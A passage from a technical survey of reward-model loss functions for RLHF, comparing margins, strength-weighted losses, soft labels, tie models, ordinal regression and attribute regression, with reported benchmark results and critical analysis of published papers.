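At the minimum of the loss with no margin, correctness contributes 2.2 to the gap and length contributes 0.4. With m = 3, the contributions are 5.1 and 0.5, so correctness counts eleven times as much as length instead of five. Most judges choose the correct response whether it is longer or shorter, so the margin adds nearly 3 to the gap in both cases, and almost all of the increase goes to correctness. The margin favours whichever feature best predicts the labels, so it would have favoured length if length had been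 the better predictor. It doesn't change which response the model scores higher in any pair, because the signs of the gaps stay the same.

### Llama 2 and its successor

Meta made the best-known use of a margin in 2023, in the reward models for Llama 2-Chat. Its annotators chose the better of two responses and then rated it "significantly better", "better", "slightly better", or "negligibly better / unsure". Meta turned these ratings into margins on two scales, a small one (1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0) and a large one (3, 2, 1 and 0). The table shows the helpfulness reward model's accuracy, in percent, on Meta's own test comparisons.

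| Margin | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better / unsure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1 | 66.9 | 59.8 | 54.5 | 62.5 |
| Small | 80.4 | 67.3 | 60.4 | 55.0 | 63.0 |
| Large | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |

The gain is largest, at 1.6 points, for the pairs with the largest margin. Switching from the small scale to the large one lowers the score on the most similar pairs by 0.7 points. Both scales give those pairs a margin of 0, so their loss function is the same in the two runs. If the drop is real, it comes from the other pairs, whose larger margins increase their gradients on the shared parameters.

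These differences are small. Meta held out 1,000 comparisons from each of 14 batches of annotation. With 14,000 test comparisons, an average near 63% has a standard error of about 0.4 points. Meta tested all three models on the same comparisons, so the differences between them are somewhat more precise than that standard error implies, but it reported no repeated runs.

The margin had a clearer effect on the scores. Test responses' scores moved towards the extremes and split into two clusters, more so with the large scale. When preferences are almost evenly split, a margin of m multiplies the gap in scores that minimizes the loss by 1/(2σ(−m)), which is 1.9 for m = 1 and 10.5 for m = 3, so a slight majority is enough to push two responses far apart. Meta warned that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such a shift in the distribution of rewards.

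Meta removed the margin for Llama 3 and went back to the plain loss because, according to Lambert's textbook, the improvement diminished as the amount of data grew. This is plausible, since a model that sees enough comparisons can learn from the choices alone which differences people judge reliably. The mix of pairs may also have mattered. As the chat models improved during the Llama 2 project, annotators rated more pairs as nearly equal and fewer as having a clear winner, and a margin based on ratings has no effect on a pair rated "negligibly better".

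### Margins from a panel of reward models

Most preference datasets have no strength ratings. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) estimated strength using ten reward models trained on the same Anthropic-HH pairs in different orders. They took the average of the ten reward gaps as the strength of each pair.

The average was negative for about a quarter of the training pairs, meaning the panel scored the rejected response higher, even though all ten models had trained on those labels. GPT-4's judgements suggest many of these labels were wrong. On validation pairs, they matched the original label for 96% of the 500 pairs with the highest strength, 54% of those with strength near zero and only 16% of the 500 with the lowest.

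The average gap then serves as the margin for a new reward model. The printed formula puts the margin outside the logarithm, where a fixed number would have no effect on training, so the intended loss is presumably −log σ(Δ − m). In one pair, the chosen response refuses to give out a singer's home address and the rejected one supplies it. The margin for this pair is 9.16, so the slope of the loss is still 0.5 when the new model's gap reaches 9.16, where the plain loss would have a slope of about 0.0001.

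A negative margin reduces the label's influence. In a pair about studying for a test, the strength is −5.86, so the slope at a gap of 0 is 0.003 instead of 0.5. The new model can score the rejected response several points higher than the chosen one before the label has much influence. For such pairs, the method in effect filters out labels that the panel's scores contradict.

Wang and colleagues found that applying the margin to all the data improved accuracy, but it added little for the strongest tenth of the pairs, where the gaps were already large. Correcting the suspicious labels seems to have mattered more than adding the margin. With the margin alone, accuracy on the original validation set peaked at around 4,500 steps and then declined, as it did with the plain loss. On validation labels from GPT-4, accuracy fluctuated considerably with both losses. It was steadier when the researchers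 also flipped or softened the labels of pairs with negative strength.

The panel probably shares the new model's biases because both learned from the same labels. If all ten models in the panel overrate length, pairs with a much longer chosen response get large margins, and the new model has to score those responses even further apart. The researchers suspect that the strongest pairs contain simple patterns that lead a model to learn non-robust features. Averaging the ten models reduces some of the randomness of training but can't remove a bias they all share.

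### Asking which preference is stronger

Ratings of strength are hard to compare between people, since two annotators who agree on the better response may still disagree about how much better it is. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, replace the rating with another comparison. The annotator sees two labelled pairs, which may have different prompts, and says which preference is stronger.

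The reward gap of the weaker pair, Δ_w, then becomes the margin for the stronger one:

L = −log σ(Δ_s − Δ_w).

The optimiser treats Δ_w as a constant, because otherwise the model could lower the loss by reversing its ranking of the weaker pair. Gaps can be compared across prompts, even though scores cannot, because the arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores cancels when one score in a pair is subtracted from the other.

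Chittepu and colleagues give this loss for reward models but ran their experiments with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model itself on preference pairs. In DPO, a response's reward is a multiple of the log-ratio between its probability under the trained model and its probability under the starting model. The margins made training unstable, so the researchers clipped them to a fixed range and computed them with a slowly updated copy of the model.

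The first experiment used UltraFeedback, a dataset in which language models have scored every response. The score difference within each pair of responses determined which of two pairs showed the stronger preference. The iterative version used every pair equally often as the stronger one. The random version matched pairs at random, so pairs with strong preferences were more often the stronger one. The table gives results for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters over six random seeds. The correlation is between the model's reward gap and the difference in UltraFeedback scores.

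| Margin | Test accuracy (%) | Correlation | RewardBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2 | 0.29 | 75.5 |
| Constant, 1 | 71.2 | 0.29 | 75.8 |
| UltraFeedback score difference | 71.9 | 0.34 | 77.5 |
| Weaker pair, iterative | 80.0 | 0.24 | 76.7 |
| Weaker pair, random | 71.1 | 0.36 | 78.9 |

A constant margin had almost no effect, which fits the derivation above, because it stretches the gaps without giving the model new information. Margins based on score differences raised the correlation, so the gaps reflected preference strength somewhat better, but accuracy rose by less than a point.

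The iterative version raised accuracy by nearly nine points, mostly by ordering weak preferences correctly, but it became somewhat less accurate on strong ones. The random version left accuracy unchanged and had the highest correlation. It also produced the best text, with a larger reward model scoring its responses above those of plain DPO 62.4% of the time, compared with 57.8% for the iterative version. Both versions use the same method and loss, so the difference in their results comes from how often each pair appears.

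In a more realistic test, GPT-4.1-mini compared the preferences, using 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs. The new labels made almost no difference to accuracy in ranking the test pairs, which was 63.0% with the random version and 62.8% with plain DPO. The win rate over plain DPO was again about 62%, five points higher than with margins from UltraFeedback's scores. These gains may not carry over to a reward model with a separate scoring head, because DPO adjusts the probabilities of whole responses.

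### Using the model's own predictions

Two other methods need no extra labels. Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *ChARM*, train reward models for chatbots that play fictional or famous characters. They keep the backbone's ability to generate text and use it to compute what they call the Act-Adaptive Margin:

m = (language-modelling loss on the rejected response) − (language-modelling loss on the chosen response).

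The margin is large when the model assigns a much higher probability to the chosen response than to the rejected one, which the researchers interpret as confidence in the label. If the rejected response is more probable, the margin is negative and the pair has less influence. The researchers also add the ordinary language-modelling loss, with a weight of 0.01, to preserve the model's ability to write dialogue.

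This margin may introduce response length as a feature. In the formula, the language-modelling loss is a sum over tokens, so the margin tends to grow with the length of the rejected response and shrink with the length of the chosen one. If the implementation follows the formula, training gives the most weight to pairs in which the labeller chose the shorter response, which would counteract a bias towards longer responses. Averaging over tokens instead would remove most of this effect.

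Fang and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models, one to judge whether a response fits the character's knowledge and the other to judge how engaging it is. They trained each on fewer than 5,000 expert-labelled pairs. The table shows percentage agreement with human labels, averaged over characters that appear in the training data and new ones.

| Training loss | Character knowledge | Engagement |
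|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 56.5 | 55.1 |
| Margin, no language-modelling term | 65.0 | 61.5 |
| Margin and language-modelling term | 68.6 | 66.4 |

These are the largest gains over a plain reward model in this group of experiments, but the baseline was close to chance on new characters (50.8% and 52.0%). A margin may help most when datasets are small and labels are subjective, because the language model's estimates of plausibility add information that a few thousand pairs cannot supply. Meta's results with more than a million pairs are consistent with that.

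The other method gives its largest margins to the pairs that are hardest to tell apart, which is the reverse of Meta's rule. Li, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *APLOT*, reason that the plain loss separates similar responses too little. They compute a cost for every combination of a chosen response i and a rejected response j in a batch:

C_ij = γ S_ij + (1 − γ)(1 − σ(r_i − r_j)).

S_ij is the cosine similarity of the two responses' final hidden states. Setting γ = 0.5 worked best. Two responses with a similarity of 0.9 and equal scores have a loss of 0.70. If the similarity is 0.2 and the chosen response scores 3 points higher than the rejected one, the loss is 0.12.

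The next step is optimal transport, which matches two sets of items at the lowest total cost. It produces a table of weights, where T_ij is how much of chosen response i is matched with rejected response j. The margin for pair i is the sum of T_ij C_ij over all j, so it depends on the rest of the batch as well as on the pair itself. This is questionable because most combinations of chosen and rejected responses involve two different prompts, and the loss leaves score differences between prompts arbitrary.

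The margins in the published formulas also seem too small to explain the results. The weights for each chosen response sum to 1/N, where N is the number of pairs in the batch, and no cost exceeds 1. A batch of 128 pairs would then have margins below 0.008, which would change the slope at a gap of 0 from 0.500 to at most 0.502. Either the implementation rescales the margins or the results have another cause.

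Li and colleagues report that APLOT scored 74.1% on RewardBench when trained on 40,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma backbone, against 64.5% for the plain loss and 66.1% for a constant margin of 1. They took the figures for the other losses from an earlier paper, so differences in training may account for part of the gap. On Reasoning, where subtle pairs should benefit most, the constant margin did slightly better than APLOT (72.7% against 72.2%). Most of APLOT's lead comes from Safety, where it scored 80.8% and the plain loss scored 59.9%.

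APLOT's advantage largely disappears in a closer comparison. Llama 3.1 8B trained with APLOT on Skywork's curated pairs scored 92.1% on RewardBench, while Skywork's own model, which uses the same backbone and the plain loss, scored 92.5%. On RM-Bench, the APLOT model scored 71.7% and Skywork's scored 70.1%.

The best-of-n results are more favourable. Li and colleagues had reward models choose among up to 405 responses from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. With several of the other losses, the gold score levelled off or fell beyond roughly 20 candidates, while with APLOT it kept rising. However, the gold reward model was trained on Skywork's pairs, and the researchers drew the tested models' training data from the same pairs. The gold model may therefore share some of the tested models' biases and miss reward hacking that exploits them.

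### Hinge, focal and other variants

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) ran a more controlled comparison in *Skywork-Reward*. They trained a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on the same set of about 80,000 pairs, once with the plain loss and once with each of seven alternatives. None of the alternatives uses strength labels, so the experiment tests only the shape of the loss.

The variants differ in the gap that they favour for a contested pair:

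- **Hinge loss**, max(0, m − Δ), has a constant slope until the gap reaches m and no slope after that. Its best gap is m for any majority, so 51% and 99% get the same gap.
- **Margin mean squared error**, (Δ − m)², also penalises gaps that exceed m. Its best gap is (2p − 1)m, which for a three-to-one split is half of m.
- **Temperature** divides the gap by a constant T inside the plain loss, so the best gap is T times the log-odds.
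- **Focal loss** multiplies the plain loss by (1 − σ(Δ))^γ, which reduces the influence of pairs that the model already orders correctly. With γ = 2, the best gap for a three-to-one split falls from 1.10 to about 0.41.

Another variant, cross-entropy, replaces the reward gap with a separate term for each response. Its loss is −log σ(r_c) − log(1 − σ(r_r)), which treats every chosen response as good and every rejected one as bad. The table shows RewardBench accuracy in percent.

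| Loss | Average | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 93.8 | 95.8 | 91.4 | 92.0 | 96.1 |
| Temperature | 93.7 | 94.3 | 91.7 | 92.7 | 96.3 |
| Focal | 93.6 | 94.3 | 91.8 | 92.0 | 96.5 |
| Focal with a penalty on near-ties | 93.4 | 93.9 | 91.5 | 92.0 | 96.5 |
| Hinge | 93.3 | 94.1 | 90.2 | 92.6 | 96.3 |
| Tempered logarithm | 92.9 | 96.4 | 87.4 | 91.8 | 96.2 |
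| Margin mean squared error | 92.3 | 90.2 | 89.0 | 93.3 | 96.7 |
| Cross-entropy | 87.6 | 74.9 | 87.3 | 94.0 | 94.5 |

The top five losses score too close together to rank, although Liu and colleagues conclude that the plain loss is the best overall. The training data overlapped with RewardBench's prompts, and removing the overlapping pairs and retraining with the plain loss raised the average from 93.8% to 94.3%, which is as large as the gap between first place and fifth. They also report only one result per loss, and a different m, γ or T might have changed the order.

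Cross-entropy is clearly worse, with Chat accuracy falling by 21 points. It requires chosen responses to score above zero and rejected ones below zero for every prompt, whereas the plain loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. The cross-entropy requirement suits pairs poorly, because the rejected response to an easy question may be good and the loss still pushes its score below zero.

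### Different features or only different gaps

Multiplying all of a reward model's scores by a positive constant changes neither its accuracy nor the response that best-of-n sampling keeps. So if accuracy really changes, the score must depend differently on some feature of the responses, though we can't tell from accuracy alone which feature it is.

By this test, most evidence suggests that fixed margins change only the gaps between scores. Chittepu and colleagues' constant margin changed neither accuracy nor correlation. Meta's margins markedly changed the distribution of scores but had a barely measurable effect on accuracy. In the Skywork trial, focal loss shrinks the gaps of contested pairs and hinge loss gives pairs the same gap whatever the size of the majority, yet both come within half a point of the plain loss. Two models can have the same accuracy and make different mistakes, so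 small changes in features could have gone unnoticed.

If the loss caused the larger gains in ChARM and APLOT, those gains must involve different features, but neither experiment identifies them. Fang and colleagues could have checked for length by comparing pairs with a longer chosen response and pairs with a longer rejected one. Li and colleagues used RM-Bench, which can separate style from content, but they report results by subject and not for the Easy and Hard comparisons. Their 1.6-point improvement could come from a weaker preference for elaborate answers or from better judgement of content in every style.

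The clearest sign of a change in features comes from the preference-over-preference experiment. Compared with plain DPO, the iterative version gained 12 points on RewardBench's Chat category and lost 6 on Reasoning. Stretching gaps could not produce these changes. The random version gained 7 points on Chat and kept its accuracy on Reasoning. Since both versions take their margins from weaker pairs, the loss on Reasoning probably comes from the greater share of weak preferences in the iterative data rather than from the margin.

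## Using preference strength as a weight, a soft label or an ordered category

The margin loss uses a label such as "much better" to set a minimum gap between two scores. The same label can instead determine the pair's weight in training, set a target probability for the preference, or serve as the category that the reward model must predict. The score means something different in each case, even when the labels and the backbone stay the same.

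### Weighting pairs by strength

The Scaled Bradley-Terry loss multiplies the plain loss by the strength s of the preference:

L = −s log σ(Δ).

In 2024, researchers at NVIDIA proposed weighting each pair's loss by preference strength for HelpSteer2, a dataset in which human annotators chose the better of two responses and rated how much better it was. The weights are 1, 2 and 3, from the weakest preference to the strongest.

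Suppose that a share p of judges prefers response A, with an average weight of s_A, and the rest prefer B, with an average weight of s_B. With Δ = r_A − r_B, the slope of the average loss is zero where p s_A σ(−Δ) = (1 − p) s_B σ(Δ), which gives

Δ = log(p / (1 − p)) + log(s_A / s_B).

If 60% of judges call A much better (weight 3) and 40% call B slightly better (weight 1), each "much better" counts as three votes. Weighting therefore raises the odds for A from 1.5 to 4.5 and the best reward gap from 0.41 to 1.50.

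When both sides use the same weight, the second term is zero and the gap is again the log-odds. If everyone who compares the misspelt answer with the clean one calls the difference slight, the 95-to-5 vote still gives a gap of 2.9, while a 60-to-40 vote in which both sides say "much better" gives only 0.4. Weighting therefore doesn't generally make the gap measure how much better a response is.

A weight can still change which features the score tracks, because a model with limited capacity has to fit some pairs at the expense of others. Suppose a reward model can read only length, and the longer response is slightly better in 60% of pairs while the shorter one is much better in the other 40%. The plain loss gives the longer response a lead of 0.41. The scaled loss gives the second group three times the weight, which changes the odds to 0.6 / (0.4 × 3) = 0.5, so the shorter response leads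 by 0.69. A constant margin could not reverse the preference like this.

Weighting also triples the influence of a "much better" label that is wrong, whereas a margin adds little to the influence of pairs that the model orders badly. The extra influence may not matter much, since Meta's results for Llama 2 suggest that strong labels tend to be more reliable.

Some developers use milder weights. *AdaJudge* (Miao, Liang and Du, 2026) uses the square root of the preference strength as the weight and combines it with a focal loss. Weights of 3 and 1 become 1.7 and 1, which would reduce the best gap in the 60-to-40 example to 0.95 if the rest of the loss were plain Bradley-Terry. The paper's controlled experiments vary the architecture but not the loss, so they don't show whether the weight helps.

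### Soft labels

A soft label replaces the choice with a target probability z that A is better than B:

L = −z log σ(Δ) − (1 − z) log σ(−Δ).

The soft-label loss equals the plain loss averaged over many judges when a share z of them prefers A. The reward gap that minimizes it is therefore again the log-odds, log(z / (1 − z)), which is 0.41 for a target z of 0.6 and 2.94 for 0.95. With a soft label, even a single judgement has a finite best gap. If the target is 0.65 and the gap is already 2, the soft-label loss narrows the gap, while the plain loss keeps widening it.

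Using soft labels requires choosing a probability for each level of preference, such as "slightly better". In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trace the method to Apple's 2024 language models and give 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 as an example for four levels. These probabilities correspond to reward gaps of 2.94, 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62. They object that such numbers are arbitrary.

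Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, suggest telling annotators what the labels mean. Their guideline defines "slightly better" as a response that 75% of the population would prefer. Their theory makes one assumption, that the labels for a pair of responses, A and B, average to the share of the population that prefers A. If that share is 80% and the only labels are 0, 0.5 and 1, the assumption holds, for example, when annotators choose 1 60% of the time and 0.5 the other 40%.

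The loss is linear in the label z, so its average depends only on the average label. The best gap is therefore the log-odds of the population's preference on every scale that satisfies the assumption. Finer labels reduce noise without changing what the score represents. The paper proves that they never raise the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models can fit random noise and appears in bounds on the error on new data.

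The guideline also makes preference strength a measure of expected agreement. An annotator who follows it should give the pair with the misspelt word a label near 0.95, even if the difference is trivial.

To test the theory, Liu, Pan and colleagues relabelled Skywork's 80,000 curated pairs with a 27-billion-parameter reward model, using its predicted probabilities in place of the population's. They drew the coarser labels at random so that their assumption held exactly. The table shows RewardBench accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs.

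| Labels | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Exact probability | 81.9 | 87.0 |
| Five levels | 81.0 | 85.8 |
| Three levels | 80.2 | 85.8 |
| Two levels | 76.7 | 82.4 |

Adding a middle label gained about 3.5 points, while going from three levels to five gained less than one. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the four kinds of label scored within about half a point of each other. Human labels may not average to the population's preference, so the gains could be smaller in practice. The finer labels also convey more of a strong reward model's judgement, which human annotators could not supply in the same form.

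### Keeping equal responses together

A soft label of 0.5 marks a tie, and the loss is then lowest when the two responses get equal rewards. The plain Bradley-Terry loss has no label for ties, so developers usually drop tied pairs or make annotators choose.

In a second experiment, Liu, Pan and colleagues kept the number of training pairs at 32,768 and varied the share of ties. Going from no ties to 25% reduced the cross-entropy against the labelling model's probabilities from 1.04 to 0.33 for Llama and from 6.48 to 0.60 for Gemma. Cross-entropy is high when a model is confidently wrong, so the ties seem to have stopped the score gaps from growing far too large. Ranking changed much less, with RewardBench accuracy staying within two points of the no-tie result at up to 75% ties. When every pair was a tie, both models fell below 50%, because giving every response the same score then minimises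 the loss.

An older method gives ties a probability of their own. In the model that Rao and Kupper published in 1967,

P(A preferred) = σ(Δ − m) and P(B preferred) = σ(−Δ − m),

and the remaining probability belongs to a tie. The first two terms are those of the margin loss, which leaves the remainder unused. Here a tied pair adds the negative log of the remainder to the loss. That term is smallest at a gap of 0, so ties pull equal responses together while clear preferences push others apart.

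Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, work out what happens when annotators can't declare a tie and choose at random instead. They write the margin as m = log θ. With θ = 5 (m = 1.61) and a true reward gap of 2 in A's favor, A wins 60% of judgements, B wins 3% and the rest are ties. Splitting the ties evenly raises A's share to 78.5%, and training with the plain Bradley-Terry loss then gives a gap of 1.3 instead of 2. At the same θ, very small gaps shrink by about 44%, and large ones shrink by at most 0.96.

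The learned gap always rises with the true gap, so with unlimited data the responses keep the same order. The value 1.3 is the log-odds of a forced choice, and it is too small only if the score is meant to reproduce the tie model's probabilities.

The researchers also propose a correction for datasets without ties, which subtracts the bias from the gap inside the loss. The bias is negative for positive gaps, so subtracting it makes that gap larger. The model can then reach the same loss with a smaller difference between the scores, so the method as described would shrink the gaps further. DPO accuracy on Anthropic-HH nonetheless rose from 53.3% to 60.4% with a 160-million-parameter language model. The reported accuracies are all multiples of 1/240, so the test may have covered only 240 pairs.

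Their main experiment uses language models to label ties in Anthropic-HH. Of more than 160,000 pairs, Llama 3 labelled 847 as ties and Qwen2 labelled 3,553. They then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model once with ordinary DPO and once with a version based on the tie model. The tie version won more comparisons as the share of ties in the training data grew, and it did best when every pair was a tie.

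That last result is weaker evidence than it looks. DPO normally starts with the trained model equal to the reference model, so every gap is 0 and the loss on ties is already at its minimum. Training on ties alone should therefore leave the model unchanged, and the result would then compare the reference model with one that ordinary DPO had trained on choices between equally good responses.

### Learning where each level begins

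Liu, Pan and colleagues criticise the tie model because it adds a parameter that developers have to tune and allows only three levels. Ordinal regression, an established statistical method for ordered categories, addresses both objections. Afsharrad and colleagues apply it to seven levels, from "much worse" through "equal" to "much better".

The method divides the possible gaps into intervals with thresholds. In the symmetric version these are ζ1 < ζ2 < ζ3 and their negatives. The probabilities of three of the levels are

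P(equal) = σ(ζ1 − Δ) − σ(−ζ1 − Δ),

P(slightly better) = σ(ζ2 − Δ) − σ(ζ1 − Δ),

P(much better) = σ(Δ − ζ3).

The loss is the negative log of the probability of the label that the annotator chose. With thresholds at 0.5, 1.5 and 3, the loss is lowest at the midpoint of the label's interval, which is a reward gap of 0 for "equal", 1 for "slightly better" and 2.25 for "better". The interval for "much better" has no upper limit, and the loss for that label is exactly the margin loss with m = ζ3. With only one threshold on each side of zero, the method is the same as the tie model.

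Training learns the thresholds together with the reward model. When every gap already lies in the right interval, training can keep lowering the loss by multiplying all scores and thresholds by the same number above 1. To prevent this, Afsharrad and colleagues penalize the squared size of the thresholds. The penalty also limits the scores, because they have to match the thresholds.

They also test the all-threshold loss, which adds a separate term for each threshold. A pair labelled "slightly better" should have a gap above ζ1 and below ζ2 and ζ3, and a gap on the wrong side of several thresholds is penalised for each one. However, the published formula assigns "equal" and "slightly better" to the same interval. If the code contains the same mistake, the results understate how well this loss can work.

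The researchers trained three backbones with 7 or 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer2 and its successor, HelpSteer3. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged here over the six combinations of backbone and dataset.

| Loss | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RM-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 75.4 | 62.8 | 37.7 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry | 76.8 | 62.0 | 39.1 |
| Soft labels | 73.8 | 59.9 | 34.2 |
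| Ordinal likelihood, symmetric thresholds | 78.5 | 63.8 | 39.3 |
| Ordinal likelihood, free thresholds | 75.1 | 60.1 | 35.7 |
| All-threshold | 75.3 | 60.7 | 35.7 |

The symmetric likelihood has the highest averages, but it came first in only 7 of the 12 comparisons (six on each benchmark). Each result comes from one random seed, and the results vary a good deal. The article gives the accuracy on Hard of the symmetric likelihood with Llama and HelpSteer2 as 48.7% in one place and 41.8% in another. We therefore can't tell from a lead of 0.2 points over Scaled Bradley-Terry on Hard whether the ordinal loss reduces reliance on style.

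Free thresholds did worse than symmetric ones. The choice of which response to call A is arbitrary, so free thresholds could mainly help by correcting for annotators who favour, for example, the response shown first. If annotators have no such habit, the extra parameters only fit noise.

The main comparison doesn't include the plain loss. In a separate test with Llama and HelpSteer2, the model trained with the plain loss made 433 errors on RewardBench, and the one trained with the symmetric likelihood made 282. When the models ranked a pair wrongly, the average gap between the two scores was 3.83 with the plain loss and 0.50 with the symmetric likelihood. Afsharrad and colleagues present this as an 87% reduction in the severity of errors, but the two models' scores are on different scales. Dividing all of a model's scores by ten would reduce the severity of its errors by 90% without changing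 any ranking. A fair comparison would divide each model's average gap on wrong pairs by its typical gap on all pairs.

They also tested whether the gaps predict the strength labels. On 448 test pairs from HelpSteer2, the model trained with the symmetric likelihood predicted the exact level 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. For the other losses, the researchers froze the trained reward models and fitted thresholds afterwards. The margin model predicted the exact level 16.1% of the time and came within one level 48.7% of the time, compared with 10.9% and 37.1% for the scaled model.

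Joint training probably helps, since the model learns to match the levels directly. But the baselines are suspiciously poor. The scaled model was wrong by 2.67 levels on average, and always predicting "equal" would do better unless at least two-thirds of the pairs had one of the two strongest labels. The error may therefore come as much from the thresholds fitted afterwards as from the scores.

### A distribution over ratings

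*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) applies ordered categories to single responses instead of pairs. The reward model keeps the output layer of the language model, and its probabilities for the numbers 1 to 9 become a distribution over ratings. The probability that A beats B is the chance that a rating drawn for A is higher than one drawn for B:

P(A beats B) = Σ_s p_A(s) · P(rating of B < s).

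The loss is the negative log of this probability for the chosen response, so training needs only ordinary pairs. To rank responses, the model uses the average rating of each one as its score.

The loss fits the probability that one response is rated higher than the other, and the response more likely to be rated higher can have the lower average rating. Suppose 60% of judges prefer A. The model could give A a rating of 2 with certainty, and give B a 60% chance of 1 and a 40% chance of 9. This matches the votes exactly, so no other ratings have a lower loss. But the average is 2 for A and 4.2 for B, so best-of-n selection by average rating would keep B. Such extreme solutions are unlikely when the model has to fit many pairs at once, but for a contested pair the loss alone doesn't determine which response has the higher average.

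The method can also use labels of good, normal or bad, which correspond to ratings of 7–9, 4–6 and 1–3. A first version counted only ratings inside these ranges. When a good response was paired with a bad one, a 7 for the good response counted as much as a 9, so nothing pushed the two responses' ratings further apart. The final version restores that push by also counting some ratings outside the ranges.

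In a test on role-playing dialogue, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 31,000 labelled pairs, either alone or combined with an equal number of general pairs. The table shows the percentage of test pairs that each method ordered correctly.

| Method | Role-play pairs only | With general pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 70.4 | 73.8 |
| Bradley-Terry with a margin | 71.0 | 75.3 |
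| Distribution over ratings | 71.3 | 74.4 |
| Distribution with quality labels | 72.1 | 75.8 |

Without quality labels, the distribution does about as well as Bradley-Terry with a margin. Replacing its loss with the plain loss lowered a 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy on general benchmarks by 1.1 to 2.1 points.

Quality labels had a clearer effect on the scores. Experts selected 100 good and 100 bad responses. The model trained only on pairs mostly scored the good ones above 5 and the bad ones below 5. Adding quality labels moved the scores of the good responses towards 7–9 and those of the bad ones towards 1–3. Training on pairs alone doesn't fix an absolute level for the scores, so the pairs-only model probably drew on what its backbone had already learned about numerical ratings.

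### When annotators use the scale differently

The table compares the best gap in A's favour under each pairwise loss when A's supporters all say "much better" and B's supporters all say "slightly better". The margins and weights are 3 and 1, the soft labels are 0.95 and 0.65, and the ordinal thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 3.

| Loss | 60% prefer A | 50% prefer A |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 0.41 | 0 |
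| Margin | 2.40 | 1.00 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry | 1.50 | 1.10 |
| Soft labels | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Ordinal likelihood | 2.50 | 1.45 |

When the votes are even but A's supporters state stronger preferences than B's, every loss that uses strength favors A. This makes sense if half the judges really do think A is much better. But A's supporters may just tend to use stronger words, and none of these losses can distinguish the two cases from the labels of one pair.

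The losses respond differently when all annotators exaggerate. If everyone says "much better" every time, Scaled Bradley-Terry becomes the plain loss multiplied by 3, and the strength labels neither help nor hurt. Soft labels would push every reward gap toward 2.94, even for pairs that deserve a smaller one. Ordinal regression can adapt if annotators still distinguish between levels but apply each one to differences that are too small, because training can lower the thresholds without changing the gaps. A distribution over ratings that is trained only on choices is unaffected, though its quality labels would be less accurate if annotators called mediocre responses good.

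Shared thresholds can't correct for a mix of cautious and emphatic annotators. Separate thresholds for each annotator could, given enough labels from each, but Afsharrad and colleagues learn one set for everyone. Their noise experiment doesn't test the effect of such differences between annotators. They moved labels up or down one level at random, so the errors tend to cancel, which wouldn't happen with an annotator who always exaggerates.

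Even with every label moved, average accuracy on RewardBench was 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for the original labels. The exact level an annotator chose therefore seems to matter little for accuracy on this benchmark, which makes it less likely that the ordinal loss does better there because it captures preference strength more finely.

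## Regression on rated attributes

A labeller can rate a single response without comparing it with another. A reward model can then learn by regression to predict the rating, using a loss that measures how far off each prediction is. NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) contains such ratings alongside the preference strengths used in the previous section. Its annotators rated two responses to each of 10,681 prompts, scoring each response from 0 to 4 on five attributes.

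The table shows an example from the annotators' guidelines. The prompt asks whether a paragraph about a pop song contains any religious comments, yes or no. Response A is "No" and response B is "There are no religious comments in the paragraph."

| Attribute | What a high rating means | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | The response does what the user wanted | 4 | 3 |
| Correctness | Nothing is false and nothing necessary is missing | 4 | 4 |
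| Coherence | The response is clear, consistent and free of repetition | 4 | 4 |
| Complexity | The language is that of an expert | 0 | 1 |
| Verbosity | The response is long for what the prompt asked | 0 | 2 |

The reward model has an ordinary backbone, but its linear head has five outputs instead of one. Output k is r_k = w_k·h, where h is again the final hidden state. If y_k is the rating for attribute k, the loss for one response is the average squared error,

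L = (1/5) Σ (r_k − y_k)².

The slope for each output is proportional to r_k − y_k. It is zero when the prediction matches the rating and, unlike the slope of the plain Bradley-Terry loss, changes sign if the prediction overshoots.

### The best prediction is the average rating

Suppose several people rate the same response on one attribute, with mean ȳ. The average squared error of a prediction r is

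(r − ȳ)² + (variance of the ratings).

The variance doesn't depend on r, so the best prediction is the mean rating for that prompt and response. The gap between the best predictions for two responses is therefore the difference between their mean ratings.

Regression reverses which of the two earlier examples has the larger gap. The plain loss gives a gap of 2.9 for the misspelt word and 0.4 for the controversial answer. Under regression, suppose one rater in ten deducts a point for the misspelt word. The two responses' mean ratings then differ by only 0.1, although 95 judges in 100 prefer the clean one. For the controversial answer, suppose 60% of raters give A a 4 and B a 1, while the other 40% give A a 2 and B a 3. The means are 3.2 and 1.8, a gap of 1.4.

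A mean also hides disagreement. A response that half the raters score 4 and half score 2 gets the same target as one that everybody scores 3. Wang and colleagues designed their diffusion reward model, described in the first section, to keep this information. Its loss is also a squared error, but the head predicts the random noise added to the ratings during training. The trained head generates a range of plausible ratings from different random starting points. In a test against repeated human annotations, its outputs were more likely to form separate clusters when people disagreed more.

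HelpSteer2 dropped about 10% of its samples because annotators' helpfulness ratings for them differed by more than two points, so strong disagreement is rare in the remaining data.

### Level and difference

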